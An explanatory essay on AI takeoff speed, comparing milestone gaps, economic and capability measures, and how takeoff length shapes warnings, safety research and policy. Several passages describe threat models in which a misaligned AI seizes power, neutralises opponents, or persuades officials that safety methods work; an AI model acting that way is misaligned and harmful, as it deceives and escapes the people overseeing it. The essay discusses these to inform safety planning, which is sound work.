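# Takeoff speed: why planning for advanced AI depends on the gaps between milestones as well as the arrival date

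## What is takeoff speed, and how does it differ from AI timelines?

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from significantly capable to far beyond human ability, and *takeoff speed* is how quickly AI passes through that period. An AI *timeline* is a forecast of the date at which AI will reach some milestone. The two are easy to confuse because both concern time, but takeoff speed is about a duration rather than a date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stressed the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), pointing out that someone can think human-level AI is a very long way off and also think that superintelligence will follow it almost immediately.

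Much of the public argument concerns dates. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They differed mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Neither estimate shows how much warning there would be, since weaker but already disruptive AI might come years or only weeks before AI reaches that level.

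To see how takeoff speed differs from timelines, suppose AI becomes able to do all the coding at a leading AI company in either January 2028 or July 2032. It then takes either six months or five years to match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| World | AI does all the coding | Gap | AI matches top experts | Wait from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, short gap | January 2028 | 6 months | July 2028 | 1½ years |
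| Early start, long gap | January 2028 | 5 years | January 2033 | 6 years |
| Late start, short gap | July 2032 | 6 months | January 2033 | 6 years |
| Late start, long gap | July 2032 | 5 years | July 2037 | 10½ years |

A forecaster who picked January 2028 for the coding milestone would be exactly right in both early-start worlds, but a government relying on that forecast still would not know whether expert-level AI would arrive that summer or in 2033. In both middle rows, expert-level AI arrives in January 2033, so a perfect forecast of that date would not distinguish them either. With the early start, people spend five of the six years alongside AI coders, which gives them time to study the systems, watch what happens to jobs and AI research, and change the law, while the late start gives them six months.

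Suppose a government waits for the coding milestone before it acts, and then needs two years to pass a law and staff an inspectorate. Whenever the milestone arrives, the inspectorate opens three years before expert-level AI if the gap is five years, and eighteen months after it if the gap is six months. For a four-year programme that begins in January 2027, both the date and the gap matter, because the programme finishes before expert-level AI in every world except the one with an early coding milestone and a short gap.

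### Where a takeoff starts and ends

A takeoff has no natural beginning or end, so a claim about its speed means little until someone defines both. Bostrom measured from the point when a machine matches a representative human adult to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measured from "significantly capable AI" to billions of AGIs, where an AGI is a system that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. Davidson conceded that these endpoints were arbitrary. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists six things people may be counting down to, including a system with some particular capability, an effect on the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

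Forecast dates depend heavily on the milestone chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is poor evidence that respondents expected a very slow takeoff, or of what they expected to happen between the two milestones, because the same survey found that the framing of a single question moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

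A *milestone gap*, the calendar time between two named levels of AI capability, is easier to argue about. The most widely used sequence of such levels in current takeoff forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The definitions below follow the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The tests for the two lower levels are plainer versions from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

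| Milestone | What the AI can do | Rough test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace all the human coders at a leading AI company | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research, making human researchers there unnecessary | The company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI |
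| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Do virtually all cognitive tasks much better than the best humans | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

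An SAR differs from an AC mostly in "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Both milestones concern work at an AI company. An AI could do all of the company's research and still be a mediocre lawyer, so TED-AI is a separate milestone. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability into general ability very rough, so forecasts of the gap between SAR and TED-AI deserve extra caution.

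Forecasters often track AI progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. AI can do some of the research that produces better algorithms. If it does a growing share, each milestone may help AI reach the next one sooner. Bostrom called the moment when a system's own work becomes the main driver of its improvement "the crossover". How much AI's contribution to research shortens the gaps between milestones is the most disputed question in the field. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs go from SAR to ASI within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing hardware arrives. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless treat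 how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

### Capability and impact

All four rungs describe what AI systems can do. Davidson distinguishes a *capabilities takeoff*, the rise in what AI can do as it approaches and passes human ability, from an *impact takeoff*, the rise in AI's effect on the world, for example on economic growth or military power. Davidson would measure the economic version from the point when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output to the point when it has set off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by raising the rate of economic growth about tenfold.

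A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson describes how the impact takeoff could be slower or faster than the capabilities takeoff. AI might surpass human ability in a year while regulation, safety worries and other bottlenecks keep it out of most of the economy. The impact takeoff would be slow if those barriers fell gradually over decades, but it could be fast if they held back weaker systems more than stronger ones. In Davidson's extreme case, rules keep AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, suddenly seizes power.

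Impact can also rise at different speeds in different places, because some uses of AI must wait for scarce physical equipment or a regulator's approval. Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably more important than capability takeoff, and harder to forecast because more factors affect it. Takeoff models are most reliable about capabilities, but most people who ask about takeoff want to know about jobs, wars and governments.

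### Bostrom's three classes

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length, and the labels have stuck.

A *slow* takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to try one approach after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties, and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom expected most preparations made beforehand to become obsolete, because people would find better solutions during the takeoff.

A *fast* takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Hardly anyone has time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on the preparations people have already made.

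A *moderate* takeoff lasts months or years. People have some time to respond, but not enough to build new political systems or security protocols, so they have to rely on existing ones.

Bostrom judged a slow takeoff improbable, though he admitted that the only historical precedents are for slow ones. The agricultural revolution took centuries to millennia, and the industrial revolution took decades to centuries.

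Twelve years later, the classes don't fit people's forecasts well. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that going from AC to ASI would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought an SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If both happen, the gap between them would be months. Nearly all of these forecasts fall into the moderate class, which includes both three-month and eight-year gaps, although a legislature or a safety team would want to distinguish between them.

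The periods being measured also differ. Bostrom's starts when AI roughly matches a human adult across the board, while a forecast of the passage from AC to ASI starts once AI can take over one profession and stops well short of "strong superintelligence".

The meanings of terms like "slow takeoff" have also shifted. *Takeoff*, a chapter in an online AI safety textbook, describes a slow takeoff as one in which capabilities improve gradually "over months or years". A two-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's classes and slow by the textbook's, yet it would leave very little time to ratify a treaty. Writers can avoid this confusion by stating the gap in months or years and naming the milestones at each end.

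### A smooth curve can still be steep

Takeoff speed is also different from continuity, though people sometimes use "fast" to mean "sudden". Speed is how long the passage between milestones takes, while continuity is whether capability rises along a trend or in jumps. The textbook chapter treats continuity as a measure of surprise. Any combination of the two is possible. If a measure of AI ability doubles every month without a single jump, it grows 4,096-fold in a year, which is fast but continuous. If another measure stays flat for five years, triples overnight when somebody finds a new method, and stays flat for five more, its growth is discontinuous but very slow, with only a threefold gain in a decade.

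The textbook contrasts nuclear weapons, which brought a sudden jump in explosive power, with computer processors, which improved along a fairly steady trend, though few would call their progress slow.

The same chapter associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, and fast takeoff with a growth rate that keeps rising. This is a shaky rule of thumb, because an exponential that doubles every month will double 120 times in ten years, while an accelerating curve could take those ten years to double once.

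Continuity matters in its own right. If progress is smooth, researchers can learn more about next year's systems from safety tests on today's, and forecasters have a better chance of seeing a dangerous capability coming. But they might see it only four months ahead, whereas the word "gradual" tends to suggest years to prepare.

### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Much of this confusion goes back to an argument that used "slow" and "fast" to describe the shape of AI progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted the "fast" view, a breakthrough within a small group, with the "slow" view, a continuous acceleration, and defended the slow view. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AGI first, and that it would already transform the economy and the military balance.

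The "slow" view therefore implies that powerful AI arrives *sooner*. Suppose two worlds both reach superintelligence in January 2033. In 2031, AI may still be just a handy tool in the world with a sharp takeoff, while it is already upending industries and armies in the world with a smooth one.

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong post, Raemon suggests that a smooth takeoff might also reach the end sooner, because AI is put to work on AI development early on. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously uses AI for that job until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, and whether smooth takeoffs do finish sooner is an empirical question, but the objection to the term "slow takeoff" doesn't depend on the answer. Raemon long took the term to mean a takeoff that lasts longer in calendar time, and expects policymakers to make similar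 mistakes. Raemon would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One commenter replied that "fast" naturally refers to the slope of the curve, a fair point that also shows that readers interpret the word differently.

People confused takeoff speed with timelines partly because Christiano, who popularised the term "slow takeoff" and is its best-known defender, happened to expect a takeoff that was both smooth and late, as Raemon recalls. The two are much harder to confuse now. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. That forecast is about a date, and a smooth takeoff could meet it. His formal test for a slow takeoff compares successive doublings of world output and includes no dates.

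The terms are clearer if "early" and "late" describe arrival dates, "fast" and "slow" describe the time between milestones, and "smooth" and "sharp" describe the shape of progress between them. A forecaster can then predict an early, fast and smooth takeoff without contradiction, and several now do.

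## How can the speed of a takeoff be measured?

Checking a forecast such as "takeoff will last two years" requires a measure of AI progress. Some measures track the growth of the world economy, and others track what AI systems can do. The economic measures use statistics that governments already publish, but they may be slow to reflect AI progress. The capability measures should reflect it sooner, but most of them are hard to observe.

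### Doublings of world output

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He would also expect an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every economic explosion would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles is always part of a longer period in which it at least doubles.

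Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent world rate of about 3%. A world that passes the test therefore goes through years of upheaval before the most extreme growth begins, which gives people time to notice and react.

Economic growth has normally passed Christiano's test in the past. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports two exceptions in estimates of world output. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, but the records are sparse. A takeoff that failed the test would be the first such jump in five thousand years.

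Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* expresses the same idea as a number by dividing each doubling time by the next one. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. This definition is close to Christiano's, but the two can disagree. The series above passes Christiano's test, though the step from 8 years to 2 is only just within the limit, and Davidson would call that step fast.

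Davidson also calculated the ratios for the past, using a long-run data set of world output:

| Doubling completed in | Years the previous doubling took | Years this doubling took | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1,055 | 539 | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 539 | 223 | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 223 | 83 | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 83 | 33 | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 33 | 31 | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 31 | 26 | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 26 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 15 | 23 | 0.7 |
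| 2019 | 23 | 19 | 1.2 |

The ratio stayed below 3 even during the industrial revolution. Christiano guessed in 2017 that the ratios during an AI takeoff would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settled slightly below 2, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20% and thought it plausible that none would reach 2. His estimates cover nearly every possibility, so the ratio is more useful for stating the disagreement than for resolving it.

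The test's drawback for planners is that nobody can be sure a takeoff has failed it until world output has doubled in a year. It also fits some views badly. In a written exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff will be fast, described a future in which "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Output would never double in a year in that future, unless one counts an AI converting the solar system to its own purposes. Yudkowsky was willing to count that, and to predict that no four-year doubling would come first.

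### From 5% growth to 20%

Another of Davidson's measures is the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 20%. Davidson chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate and would suggest something strange was going on, and 20% because people would probably be struggling to keep up at that rate. A rebound from a war or disaster doesn't count. By Davidson's figures, growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, but the five-year average last did so in 1974, so a single year above 5% would be a poor sign that a takeoff had started.

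The advantage of this measure is that it gives an answer in calendar time, such as "three years from 5% to 20% growth", which a finance minister can understand without knowing about doubling ratios. But these endpoints are arbitrary too. At 20% growth, output doubles in just under four years, so the measurement stops at about the pace that Christiano's test requires *before* explosive growth. The result is the same whether growth then levels off or climbs to 100%.

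Both economic measures also share the weaknesses of output as a statistic. In the growth model Davidson uses, an unlimited supply of thinking raises output only about fourfold while physical capital and technology stay fixed, because building a house, for example, takes materials as well as planning. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might not come close to doubling output.

Price indexes can also hide large differences in what AI can produce. Suppose AI lowers the price of goods that make up half the cost of a fixed basket and leaves other prices unchanged. If those goods become ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of what it did. If their prices fall a thousandfold further, the basket still costs about 50% of what it did.

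### The share of cognitive work AI could do

Davidson's main measure is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them, and it doesn't use output. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not.

To get a percentage, Davidson weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020. A doctor who earns $200 an hour and reads scans for ten hours a week adds $2,000 a week to the weight of scan-reading. Ten clerks who earn $20 an hour and each spend ten hours a week on email add the same amount to the weight of email.

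AI "could readily automate" a task only if the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. An AI able to do half of all cognitive work would not meet this condition if the world's hardware could run only one copy of it. The AI doesn't have to be deployed yet, so delays caused by cautious managers and slow regulators don't affect the measure. Davidson estimated that actually automating the first 20% would add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

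No statistical office collects anything like this, and Davidson concedes that capability measures risk relying on concepts that come from a growth model and aren't firmly grounded in reality. Weighting by pay is also a problem because AI researchers earn a tiny share of the world's wages. If AI took over all of their work, the percentage would barely move, even though that change is the one most likely to speed up everything else.

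Davidson also suggests timing how long AI takes to go from doubling humanity's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten. This avoids having to decide when AI has become "general", but it requires estimating what people would have achieved without AI.

### Gaps on the AI research ladder

The AI Futures Project forecasts the gaps between milestones centred on AI research. People at a leading company still contribute to research between Automated Coder (AC) and Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), but not between SAR and superintelligence (ASI). Between SAR and ASI, the project also tracks a Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher.

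These gaps cover the stage at which AI progress might speed up further AI progress, and people inside an AI company can see some of the evidence directly, such as which tasks engineers still do by hand. The tests are hard to apply, though. No company is likely to have to choose between laying off all its software engineers and giving up AI coding tools. The definition of ASI needs a scale on which one gap in skill can be twice another. Chess ratings allow that comparison, but law and management have no equivalent. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Even a well-documented ASI might not yet have changed anything outside its data centre.

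### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objects to measuring takeoff by world output. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for anyone trying to reduce the risks of AI is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to change the outcome. AI capabilities would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return. But different capabilities might cause each one, after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

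Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control before AI speeds up the whole economy. For the economy to speed up, companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms, and the AI has to cost less than the workers it replaces. A single brilliant system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it could be well worth the price to a political faction. To gain control, a misaligned system might only need to persuade officials that existing safety methods work, when many respected people already think so. Rival powers might also hoard their best systems, so the technology never reaches the market.

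European colonialism is a loose precedent for power shifting, perhaps irreversibly, while economic growth looks ordinary. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and this one involves centuries rather than months.

Economic output can also make a fast takeoff look slow. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government and a technology company pool their computing power and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. This takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though people have hardly any time to respond.

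Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the run-up to the point of no return: small failures that people can learn from, AI systems that differ from one another, widespread alarm, many competing projects, and a world already in turmoil. These conditions matter to planners, but two observers could easily disagree about whether alarm was widespread, and no quarterly statistic could settle the disagreement.

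Davidson accepts that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist, and puts more emphasis on capability measures for related reasons. The *Takeoff speeds report* still uses growth to measure impact, because output correlates with military power, technological progress and a civilisation's total productive capacity. Davidson also expects growth to hold steady or slow without advanced AI or a comparable breakthrough, so a lasting acceleration with no other obvious cause would be good evidence that AI caused it.

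According to Kokotajlo, Christiano heard the objection and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy and profit from one generation before a substantially better one appeared. The two disagree about an order of events that nobody has yet observed. Kokotajlo's argument is a strong reason not to use growth as a warning sign, but a much weaker reason not to use it to measure how far AI has changed material life.

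Another way to measure takeoff speed is by progress in physical technology. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year once AI did all their scientists' thinking. On a classic fast-takeoff view, this number barely changes during some months of rapid improvement in AI software, and then centuries of progress arrive within months or even days. On a slow-takeoff view, it starts to rise earlier, because AI must automate its own physical supply chain to keep accelerating, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. This measure bears more directly than output on who could win a war, though someone has to judge what counts as a "year of progress" in robotics.

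### When capability and growth come apart

Steady progress in AI can produce a sudden jump in growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, points out that AI might be too small a part of the economy to matter until just before it dominates. A reply to the post considers a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. The result depends on how fast AI output grows. The table holds human output at 100 and shows AI output either tripling or growing tenfold each year.

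| Year | AI output (tripling) | Growth of the economy | AI output (tenfold) | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | | 0.01 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 11 | 7% | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 33 | 20% | 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 82% |
| 5 | 300 | 100% | 1,000 | 450% |

In the tripling economy, output almost doubles over the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling before the one-year doubling in year 5, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. With tenfold growth, the first one-year doubling begins when AI has added only about an eighth to the economy, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases. The dividing line between slow and fast is roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

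The choice of measure matters just as much. Yearly growth in the "slow" economy climbs from 5% to 20% in about sixteen months, which few governments would consider slow.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the revenue of leading AI companies was growing around 4.1-fold a year, which is on the fast side of the line. But revenue is a rough measure of AI's output, and fast-growing industries usually slow down long before they rival the rest of the economy. AI is also an imperfect substitute for people, which would slow growth further.

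AI capabilities can also rise quickly while economic growth stays at its usual rate. Yudkowsky gave vaccines as an example in his exchange with Christiano. He said scientists could already design one in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would bring almost no benefit. He expected such barriers to hold until an AI was capable enough to get around them.

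Slow adoption is also a reason for calm. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't particularly worried about AI catastrophe expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. Some think AI scientists would speed up research only modestly, or only offset a slowdown that was coming anyway. Past technologies support this view, since firms had to reorganise their work before electric motors and computers paid off, and reorganising can even reduce output for a while.

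The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising. The impact takeoff would then be faster than the capabilities takeoff, a case Davidson describes, but nobody has yet shown that this will happen.

A stronger reply is that some important uses of AI need hardly any adoption by the wider economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, and Davidson did not expect regulation or integration work to cause large delays in AI research or chip manufacturing. Slow diffusion would then give workers more time to adjust without giving much extra time to the people trying to keep AI under control.

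### The American economy in late 2026

US statistics give some idea of how much of this has reached the economy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

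The longer comparisons are much less dramatic. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year before. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost identical to the 2.2% average since 1947.

A single quarter of data is weak evidence either way. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows annualised GDP growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The BLS initially estimated that productivity rose 3.6% in the third quarter. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) suggested that the surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while output grew strongly, but cautioned that the productivity figures are volatile.

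Building AI adds to GDP even if no one gets much use out of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply while most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged that AI had had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. They did most of that analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

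Signs of AI's effects are clearer in industries closer to the technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) that the sector's productivity has risen unusually quickly since generative AI arrived, much faster than in the economy as a whole. The bank's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mentioned AI when they discussed productivity on earnings calls, though the effects were not clear in aggregate data. Workers' share of output in nonfarm businesses fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. The share might fall if AI were replacing labour, but it can fall for other reasons too.

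By contrast, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated early in 2026 that the length of coding task frontier AI could handle was doubling about every four months. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That was very fast growth for a product, but the revenue was equivalent to less than 0.01% of US GDP.

Takeoff has not begun by the economic measures. Davidson counts it as starting when world growth reaches 5%, and the US alone has reached 4.3% for a single quarter. Powerful AI could still be close, because growth would look much the same if its economic effects lagged.

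These figures imply that if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and doubles world output within a year or two, no four-year doubling will have come first, however smoothly AI improved. Someone who forecasts superintelligence that soon must therefore expect either a fast takeoff by Christiano's test or years of delay before superintelligence transforms the economy.

### Measures for different decisions

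A labour ministry planning retraining schemes needs to know how quickly AI is taking over work. Adoption by firms, hiring by occupation, wages, and productivity by industry are more useful to it than the date of an SAR. Davidson's share of automatable tasks could give some warning if it could be measured, since it would show which jobs AI could enter within a year. The ministry can tolerate some lag in its data because slow adoption also delays job losses.

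A safety team at an AI company has to test each system before the company relies on it to build the next, so it needs to know the gaps from AC to SAR and from SAR to ASI, and how much of the company's research is already done by AI. If the team waited for world growth to reach 5%, the company might already have passed every milestone by then.

Davidson suggests that a defence ministry measure takeoff speed as the time between two milestones. The first is AI that convinces more than 30% of world leaders that the technology will be transformative. The second is AI that gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. No model forecasts that interval directly. Analysts would first have to replace both milestones with quantities a model can calculate, such as a growth rate or the share of tasks automated, and these might not reflect a rival's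 military lead.

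## Which decisions depend on takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed matters to decisions that rely on something happening between milestones, such as an experiment, a warning or a vote in a legislature. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists several of these. A fast takeoff leaves less time for clear signs of danger to appear and for researchers to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Rivals have less time to catch up with the leader, and weaker AI has less time to change the world before much stronger AI arrives. Legislatures and regulators also have less time to respond, which matters to almost any plan that involves a government.

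### Warnings before danger

Davidson has two kinds of warning in mind: clear evidence that AI is dangerous, such as a misaligned system trying to gain power, and clear evidence that AI will transform the world. In a fast takeoff, people have less time to act on either, and fewer people are paying attention.

A warning helps only if it comes before the point of no return and people outside the company hear about it, take it seriously and have time to act. A long gap between milestones makes an early warning more likely and leaves more time to act on it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone hears the warning or believes it.

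Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which capabilities rise quickly inside AI companies while the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. Outsiders would then have little idea of what the newest systems could do until a company released them. A government that plans to wait for warnings therefore needs access to companies' internal results, and it needs that access sooner if the gaps between milestones are short.

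People may also get used to AI. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post by the Effective Altruism Forum user KR, considers how people might react to years of living with capable systems. They might come to see AI, like nuclear power, as something that obviously needs extensive safety measures, perhaps after an accident like Chernobyl. Or each year without a catastrophe might convince more people that the worriers are alarmists. KR finds complacency more plausible. Scientists investigated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but that danger had an obvious threshold, the moment of detonation. If AI improves gradually, researchers may not check each small step as carefully.

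The record so far gives some support to KR's worry. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

Someone who expects only months between milestones should put safeguards in place before any warning comes. If they expect years, they can delay some of the more burdensome measures until there is evidence for them, but they should agree with others beforehand on what would count as evidence.

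### Learning from weaker systems

Before companies build AI that could escape human control, they may build systems that are similar in structure and behaviour but not capable enough to escape. Davidson expects alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, to be especially valuable on those systems because of this similarity.

The length of the gap limits how much of this research people can do. Suppose a project takes six months from the first experiment to a result that others can build on. A three-year gap has room for six projects in a row, each building on the last, while a six-month gap has room for one. A company could run six projects at once, but none of them could start from the others' results. AI assistants might shorten each project, though some experiments would still have to wait for a long training run.

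Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord made an early version of this case in a 2014 essay. They pointed out that nobody knew what form advanced AI would take, so specific safety work might turn out to be useless. During a slow takeoff, researchers would have a much better idea of the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also match or exceed concern about climate change, and the amount of safety work might grow to hundreds of times what people had done before. These multipliers are guesses, but even much smaller ones would mean most of the useful work happens during a slow takeoff rather than before it.

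Researchers disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first one where failure would be irreversible. In a remark quoted in the LessWrong discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, Christiano agrees but rejects the further claim that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures.

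Clara Collier, a critic of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario only makes sense if the first AGI is radically different from the systems before it. If that is right, smooth progress weakens the book's case. But even with smooth progress, companies in a race might fail on the critical try because they skipped tests they could have run.

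KR adds that many small steps, each with a small risk, are not necessarily safer than one big leap, and that lessons from early systems may not apply to much later ones. KR still expects engineers who move in small steps to catch more problems.

### What safety researchers should work on

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed changes the work of reducing existential risks, such as human extinction.

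In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, so people who already worry about existential risk have to do most of the alignment research themselves. They can work the way scientists in any normal field do, by picking a technical problem and trying to solve it.

In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems first show up in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies do a lot of work on them for their own reasons. People who start early should then predict which parts of this work companies will neglect. Shlegeris described this as collaborating across time with the much larger number of researchers who will one day have to align powerful systems, and who may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Choosing a project then requires predicting how people will think and act, including what will be obvious to whom, and when.

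One of Shlegeris's examples is "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Shlegeris came to think that people would use simple versions of such methods anyway, because the simple versions are fairly obvious. On this view, early researchers contributed mainly by working out how far the methods could go. Someone who expects a slow takeoff might therefore spend less time showing that debate works in an easy case and more time finding out where it fails.

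Part of Shlegeris's slow-takeoff world has arrived without the economic upheaval. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), written by people with very different expectations about takeoff, records their agreement that nobody had solved alignment even for current systems and that tests often failed to detect misalignment. A fast takeoff that began now would differ somewhat from the one Shlegeris described, because these problems are already visible.

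Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence it, because a slow takeoff would probably bring much more safety work. But they thought safety researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, because few others would have contributed by then, so each extra piece of work would count for more.

To illustrate the second conclusion, suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and a slow one has an 80% chance. Suppose also that a slow takeoff would attract 100 times as much safety work, and that the value of an extra project is inversely proportional to the amount of work others do. A project aimed at the fast takeoff would then be 100 times as valuable if that takeoff happened. Because the fast takeoff is a quarter as likely, the project's expected value would be 25 times that of one aimed at the slow takeoff.

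The two conclusions are compatible because most research projects hardly affect the odds of a fast takeoff, while strategic choices might. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain, which might be hard to understand and control. That would be especially bad in a fast takeoff, but AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook this advantage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warned that researchers who publicise the power of self-improving AI might encourage others to build it.

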